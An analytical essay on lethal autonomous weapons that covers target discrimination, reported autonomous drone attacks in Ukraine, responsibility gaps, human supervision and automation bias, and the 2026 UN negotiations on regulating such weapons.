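Wood accepts that neither people nor machines can reliably tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniform and no fighting is going on. In that case, the law requires attackers to treat people as civilians until they take a direct part in hostilities. He suggests programming the weapon to hold its fire until it detects someone using a weapon against friendly troops or protected people. Detecting this again depends partly on recognising objects.

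The proposal reduces the relevance problem by making the weapon less useful. A fighter who acts as a lookout, carries supplies or uses a mobile phone to direct mortar fire may be a lawful target, but Wood concedes that these activities are hard to detect. A weapon programmed cautiously would not attack these people. It would be much less effective against insurgents but would also kill fewer civilians by mistake.

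Even the narrow rule requires some judgment about context. If a shopkeeper points a rifle at looters, a weapon that recognises only the rifle and the people in front of it might classify him as a fighter attacking civilians. Wood thinks such a rule is unlikely to lead to attacks on protected people. That may be true in most places, but it seems less likely to be true in a city where the police have disappeared and many civilians carry guns, which is the kind of setting where his proposal is most needed.

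#### Targets that change after launch

Tan describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that it detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on the tanks as a group, and they are no longer together.

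For a weapon that can recognise tanks, this may be a minor problem, because each tank is still likely to be a military target. It would be more serious if some of the crews had surrendered in the meantime. Wood is right that the law requires a clear sign of surrender, but a sign that is clear to a nearby infantry unit may be invisible to a drone that arrives later. The drone's user could reply that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. But the user partly determines what is available by choosing the sensors, the length of the flight and whether the drone can receive messages.

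A shorter flight leaves less time for anything to change. If the army cannot shorten it, the drone needs to check the facts that are most likely to have changed. Designers can anticipate some of these changes, such as soldiers raising their hands or a white flag. Wood himself says that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacitated enemies or be restricted to attacking enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. A limit on area alone does not satisfy this condition if wounded soldiers may be inside the area.

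### Roles with few civilians

Sparrow criticises autonomous weapons but agrees with much of this. He argues that telling lawful from unlawful targets is much easier in some restricted roles. There are few civilian submarines, and military systems are relatively simple to identify in air combat, attacks on air defences and fire against enemy artillery. Tanks also tend to have a distinctive shape, radar signature and heat signature.

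An army can go further and confine the weapon to a "kill box", a carefully marked area in which it may attack. If the area is in the air, in space or under water, or if civilians have had enough warning to leave, the army may be able to guarantee that destroying any military object inside it would be justified. Sparrow considers relying on warnings more controversial, and some people will always be too old, ill or frightened to leave.

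Restricting the area does less to protect enemies who have surrendered or can no longer fight. A ship with its guns destroyed, or one whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as a ship that can still fight. Sparrow suggests that vehicles and ships could carry beacons to signal surrender, which would be more practical than giving one to every soldier. But he still thinks that recognising when damage has left an enemy unable to fight is a profound problem.

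He concludes that autonomous weapons are unlikely to meet the law's requirements against insurgents or infantry in cities in the foreseeable future. Against ships, tanks, artillery and aircraft in a limited area, they may tell lawful from unlawful targets very reliably, perhaps better than people can. He therefore rejects the claim that they are inherently indiscriminate. He bases his case for banning them on respect for the enemy's humanity, and better test results would not affect that argument.

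Sparrow and Wood mainly disagree about cities. Wood compares the drone in the command centre with the bomb that the attacker would otherwise use. Sparrow argues that the right standard may be perfection where innocent lives are at stake, since a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. But soldiers may lawfully carry out attacks that they expect to kill some civilians, so perfection would have to mean that nobody attacks civilians deliberately or through negligence. Whether sending in the drone is negligent then depends on how well the commander knows its error rate in similar buildings, and tests can help to establish that rate.

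### What is known about use in Ukraine

There are two widely reported cases of autonomous weapons killing people in the war in Ukraine. Both became public in the summer of 2026, but the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

#### The drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human control. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the reported attack to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

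Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who supplied the technology, said that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to a "Terminator mode", he said, in which they searched an area and attacked whatever their software detected. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware reports that people later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

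According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* ("Terminators at the Front"), Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself and described it as a single trial that the army had not repeated on a larger scale. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, notes that no recording of the attack exists. It adds that the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and that an officer from a different unit said his troops always keep an operator in control.

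The test therefore probably took place, but the deaths are inferred from what people found afterwards, at a front where many other weapons were in use. The test also provides almost no evidence about reliability. Even if all ten drones had attacked only lawful targets, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. No published account reports how many of the drones hit anything, or whether any of them ignored or attacked someone who was wounded or trying to surrender.

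The army seems to have relied on the location instead of the drones' ability to distinguish targets. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in the area would die. This resembles Wood's trench. In a stretch of the front without civilians, it might satisfy the rule of distinction as it applies to civilians, but it would not protect soldiers who were hors de combat.

#### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

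The second case, which the New York Times reported on 24 August, has much better evidence. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises what Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the people who examined the wreckage told the Times. Russian operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and the drone's software chose the exact target during the last part of the flight.

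Investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer from the drone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Nvidia confirmed from photographs of recovered drones that the computers were its Jetson Orin modules, which sell for a few hundred dollars. The data on the computer was not encrypted, so investigators could examine its images of the terrain and the code specifying which kinds of object to attack. Ukrainian air defence officials said that the drone flew in a group of about six and that none emitted radio signals.

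According to Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?* ("The first such attack in Ukraine?"), Ukrainian commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had computers of this kind and no antennas, and the later investigation supported their suspicion. The exact target is less certain, but the experts thought that the drone was probably heading for propane tanks because its designers had trained it to recognise them. The investigators were also Ukrainian, and nobody appears to have published the code for others to check. The news sites that repeated the story relied on the Times, so they do not independently confirm it.

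Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. Her claim is only about Russian drones and civilian deaths, so it does not conflict with the earlier Ukrainian report. Earlier deaths of this kind may have gone undocumented, because most drones leave little wreckage to examine.

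The three people died when the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near them as they sheltered below. The software had not mistaken them for a target. This was a failure of navigation, and a simple missile could have hit the same wall. Human operators had also decided to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. The Ukrainian drone expert Vadym Kushnikov described the drone to the Times as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained to track specific objects.

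The relevance problem may still have played a part. According to the published accounts, the software looked for landmarks and for objects to attack, and nothing in them suggests that it checked for people near its target. If it did not, it would have attacked the propane tanks whether the petrol station was empty or crowded. Its designers could have added such a check, but it is not clear that they wanted one.

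Neither case supports an estimate of how reliable these weapons are, because nobody outside the two armies knows how many autonomous drones have flown, what they attacked or how often they were wrong. Even the armies' own figures could soon be out of date. In Zaporizhzhia, people have hung about 240 miles of netting against drones and put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Russia would learn little about how its software performs there now from a test on uncovered propane tanks.

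## Who is responsible when a weapon misses what mattered

Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in Zaporizhzhia, because Russian operators chose to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. It is harder to assign if everyone involved took care and the weapon still killed people because of a fact nobody had thought of. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that such deaths would fall into a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

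### The argument for a responsibility gap

Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and considers who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict what a machine that learns will choose to do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

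The aircraft in this story knows about the surrender and attacks anyway. A much simpler machine could create the same difficulty by failing to notice something:

1. People deserve blame for a wrongful death only if they could have foreseen it and could have prevented it.
2. When a weapon fails to find what is relevant, it kills wrongly because of a fact that nobody listed beforehand.
3. The designer and the commander therefore could not have foreseen the death, and after launch they could no longer prevent it.
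4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. Nobody, then, deserves blame for the death.

Writers on responsibility rarely derive a responsibility gap from the frame problem. Klincewicz (2015) discusses both subjects but does not link them in this way. He raises responsibility when he considers weapons without a communication link. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) traces the difficulty of assigning responsibility to unpredictability, especially in weapons that go on learning. He comes closest to the relevance problem when he contrasts war with chess, arguing that in war nobody can precisely define the conditions in which a principle such as military necessity applies.

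Most participants in the debate accept that the machine is not to blame. Miller argues that robots cannot be blamed because they have no consciousness or intentions and cannot respond to moral reasons as such. He also rejects the comparison with companies, which have legal duties although they have no minds of their own. Unlike a robot, a company consists partly of people, whose actions make up what the company does.

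### Foreseeing that something will go wrong

The argument is weakest in its claim about foresight. People may have been able to foresee a death of this kind even though nobody listed the family in the truck. A driver who speeds through fog knows that someone may be on the road ahead, and if she hits a cyclist, we blame her whether or not she had thought of cyclists.

A commander can be in the same position. Suppose he plans 200 attacks in a town, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongful because of some unlisted fact. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. He has good reason to expect a wrongful attack, even though he cannot say which one it will be or what the weapon will overlook.

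In practice the commander will not know the figure of 1 per cent, and if he uses the weapon outside the tested conditions, he has no evidence that the figure is low. In law, a person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A commander is probably reckless if he sends the weapon into a market knowing that its makers tested it only on empty roads. If he never asked where they tested it, he is probably negligent.

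Miller similarly concludes that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they decided to use it when they knew, or should have known, that its effects would be unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller appeals to the precautionary principle, because people who know too little about how a technology works cannot be confident that using it complies with their other moral principles.

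But foresight of this general kind cannot be enough for blame. Every gunner knows that a shell may kill someone nobody expected to be there, and not every such death is somebody's fault. Blame also depends on how large the risk was, what the attack was meant to achieve and what the commander did to make the attack safer. Miller thinks unpredictability may be acceptable if the weapon does not learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates in an area that civilians left long ago.

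This leaves the case in which a commander takes a small, justified risk within the tested conditions and the weapon kills a family. Nobody deserves blame, but the same is true when a carefully aimed shell kills a family hidden in a truck, and people usually call that a tragic accident. Someone who agrees with Sparrow could answer that a shell does not select its target, whereas a soldier at the roadside would have decided to shoot and could be asked for his reasons. That difference is real, but a careful soldier who could not see the family would not have been to blame either, so replacing him with a machine does not remove a person who would have deserved blame.

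The law leaves a wider gap in responsibility than morality does. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the harm or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events, and a commander who accepted a 1 per cent risk in each attack may have done neither. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in the Galić case (2003), holding that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence is not.

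### The Rendulic rule

Courts had to decide how much a commander should have known long before autonomous weapons existed. In the autumn of 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated across northern Norway. His troops drove out the population of Finnmark and destroyed their homes because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge because he had made an honest judgment on the facts as they appeared to him. Under what lawyers now call the Rendulic rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what came out later.

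The rule does not excuse commanders who avoid finding things out, because they still have a duty to verify their targets. A commander using an autonomous weapon also needs information about the weapon. A test report is available to him much as a reconnaissance report is, and he should have read both.

Suppose an army sends a loitering weapon to destroy military trucks on a supply road. The weapon's designer tested it only on roads closed to civilians. The commander releases it at nine o'clock. At half past nine, a family fleeing the fighting climbs into one of the trucks, and at ten the weapon destroys the truck and kills them. An operator was watching and had 15 seconds to cancel the attack. The truck was a lawful target, but assume the harm to the family was excessive relative to the value of destroying it.

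| | Probably to blame if | Probably not to blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | she knew that army trucks often pick up refugees, and did not tell the army that she had left passengers out of the tests | she tested for everything she could reasonably think of, and stated the limits of the tests |
| Commander | he had reports of refugees on the road, or had not read the test report | he knew the limits of the tests, and a flight that morning had confirmed that the road was closed and empty of civilians |
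| Operator | the picture showed the family and he had time to react | the screen showed only a label reading "military truck" |

If any of the three people failed to do what they reasonably could, that person is to blame. The responsibility gap is therefore much smaller than the original argument suggests.

But an army can also make it easy for its operators and commanders to have a good excuse. It can buy a weapon that sends back no pictures, give the operator a screen that shows only labels, and keep the test report from the commander. The blame then moves to whoever made these arrangements.

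The case is harder if the weapon's own camera recorded the family climbing into the truck. If the weapon sent the pictures to headquarters, the information was arguably available to the commander even if nobody looked at them, but it was not available if the weapon had no link. It is unclear how a court would treat a commander who chose a weapon without a link when one with a link was available.

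### Placing responsibility with people

Schieman rejected the responsibility gap in *The Soldier's Share* (2022), before he wrote about whether machines can follow the laws of war. He regards an autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool that can cause morally important harm but deserves neither praise nor blame, so responsibility for its use works roughly as it does for existing "smart" weapons. He expects some difficulty as weapons become more intelligent and behave in ways nobody predicted, but he thinks shared responsibility and command responsibility are enough to deal with it.

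Command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons perfectly. In its usual legal form, the doctrine makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. A weapon has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime, which means there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Schieman's comparison with smart weapons avoids this problem by treating the attack as the commander's own act, but responsibility then depends again on what the commander could have foreseen.

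#### Joint responsibility

Miller explains how several people can be responsible for one death. In his example, a soldier on the ground reports that a man is planting a roadside bomb. A drone crew watches the man from several angles and confirms the report, and their commander orders the operator to fire. They all act towards a shared end that depends on each of them doing their part. Each is therefore responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

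Miller's account works better for a drone crew than for the makers of an autonomous weapon. A programmer who trained the classifier three years earlier had no aims for this truck, and nobody aimed to kill the family. The account also covers joint omissions, so the designers and the army could be jointly responsible for failing to test for passengers. But if hundreds of people worked on the weapon, each can plausibly reply that thinking of passengers was someone else's job.

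Miller proposes that institutions redesign jobs to give people new duties, and hold them to account if they neglect them. An army could, for example, require a named officer to sign a statement before each mission that the conditions match those in which the weapon was tested. If the officer signs without checking and the weapon kills a family, that officer is to blame.

This is probably the most practical remedy, because it settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. But it could also produce scapegoats, because the officer can compare the mission with the list of tested conditions but cannot confirm that the list contains everything that matters. Punishing the officer for a fact missing from the list would be as unfair as punishing the commander for it.

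#### Imputed accountability

Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, doubts that existing practices are enough for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). She argues that it is difficult to hold individuals to account because people make decisions about a weapon's behaviour throughout its life, from procurement to the review after a mission. Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but most have no procedure for doing so. Governments could agree on better rules, but some benefit from a loose legal framework.

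Reed therefore proposes "imputed accountability", which holds a person or institution liable for a violation even if they did not commit it. Many legal systems similarly make employers pay for harm that their employees cause at work. Additional Protocol I also makes a state responsible for what members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations.

Such a rule could suit relevance failures because it need not depend on whether anyone foresaw the missing fact. Relatives of the family in the truck could receive compensation and an explanation even if everyone had been careful. But liability without fault is not blame, and it would be unfair to imprison a defence minister for a death she could not have foreseen. Imputation would not satisfy Sparrow if he wants someone who deserves blame. It might satisfy Reed, who thinks people should be able to demand a reckoning from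 other people for a killing, though she sees "vanishingly small prospects" of achieving accountability.

### A person watching the weapon

Another remedy is to have someone supervise the weapon and notice what it misses. In the usual terms, which Miller adopts, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until the person decides, and "on the loop" if it can fire by itself but the person can override it. Miller would prohibit weapons with nobody in or on the loop, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. One possible reason is MacIntosh's worry that enemies could take over the link.

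*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) points out that without supervision, the person who activates a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A supervisor can learn this before the weapon fires. But a supervisor who sees only what the weapon has selected won't see anything it left out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, and ten of them would be wrongful because of something it has overlooked. In six of these, the overlooked fact does not appear on the supervisor's screen, so even a perfect supervisor would approve the attack. In the other four, the fact is visible, and a busy supervisor notices it half the time. Eight of the ten attacks therefore go ahead. Giving the supervisor more time could prevent at most two of those eight. The supervisor needs another source of information to catch the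 other six, such as unfiltered video or a report from someone near the target.

The supervisor in this example also sees 99 sound proposals for every bad one. People who work with a system that is nearly always right tend to trust it too much, which is called automation bias. Time pressure makes this worse. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming towards them, and they had little other information.

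#### Volume and speed

Armies now attack targets at a rate that could make careful review difficult. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The killer robots are already here"), citing a Guardian report of November 2026, states that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. It adds that the United States and Israel have used AI-based targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza.

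A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on each. If 20 officers were on duty at all times and one officer reviewed each target, they would have had about 29 minutes per target. Five officers would have had about seven minutes. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war began. Judging the supervision would require knowing how many people reviewed the targets, what they could see and how often they rejected one.

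Supervision becomes much harder with a swarm of autonomous weapons. If 50 drones each find a target within the same minute, a single operator has just over a second for each. The operator could stop the whole swarm but could not make 50 separate judgments about what matters.

#### When people miss what matters

People can also make mistakes when they have plenty of time. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. They fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation and had been carrying containers of water. An investigation by the US Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. It found no violation of the law of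 war, and the Pentagon did not punish anyone.

People made every decision in this case, and they still missed the facts that mattered. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly say that human control guarantees neither good judgment nor accountability. But the case does not show that a machine would have done better. A machine might have recognised the containers or attacked the car in the first hour.

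Investigators could at least question the people involved about why they believed what they did. A weapon's records may be more accurate than human memory, and investigators in Ukraine read a drone's list of target types from its computer. But a record of what a network detected does not show why the network gave no weight to the rest.

### What governments have agreed

Official texts approach the problem through predictability, context and control. Neither the American directive nor the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mentions the frame problem. The draft comes closest when it prohibits using these weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances.

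How strict this rule is depends on how much detail users have to anticipate. If they must anticipate every effect, they could use hardly any weapon in an open environment. If they only have to know the worst the weapon could do, a small enough area and warhead might satisfy the rule even if the weapon recognised nothing. The draft's practical measures suggest the more lenient reading. They include limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. Under the draft, users should also restrict the weapon to military objects within a defined perimeter, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance through learning, without human intervention.

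The draft states that people and states remain accountable at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This makes clear who has legal duties, but not whether anyone is to blame if they all fulfil those duties and the weapon still kills a family. The draft also includes measures that would make blame easier to assign, such as a responsible chain of command, training in the weapon's limitations, and investigations of incidents that may have broken the law.

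The experts adopted a revised version by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chairman presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text still required human judgment and control, and that its measures for reducing risk depended on users being able to understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

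Governments also disagree about what the agreed words mean. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. On this reading, a weapon that nobody watches after launch could comply. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that these weapons could reduce harm.

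The International Committee of the Red Cross would go much further, prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A civilian truck carrying weapons is a military objective only because of its use, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it. The proposal would remove many of the decisions in which context matters most, because a tank stays military whatever it is doing, while the truck stops being a target once someone unloads it. Some decisions would still depend on context, because a tank's crew could surrender or civilians could be standing next to it.

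#### The November 2026 conference

In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal issued before the convention's review conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch and two other organisations listed the erosion of accountability among the dangers of these weapons and asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

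Anews reports that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Russia led the opposition, and the United States was also unwilling to commit to a binding treaty. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Britain had welcomed the experts' report in September and asked for a mandate that could win broad support.

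The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. The parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will again work by consensus and will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.
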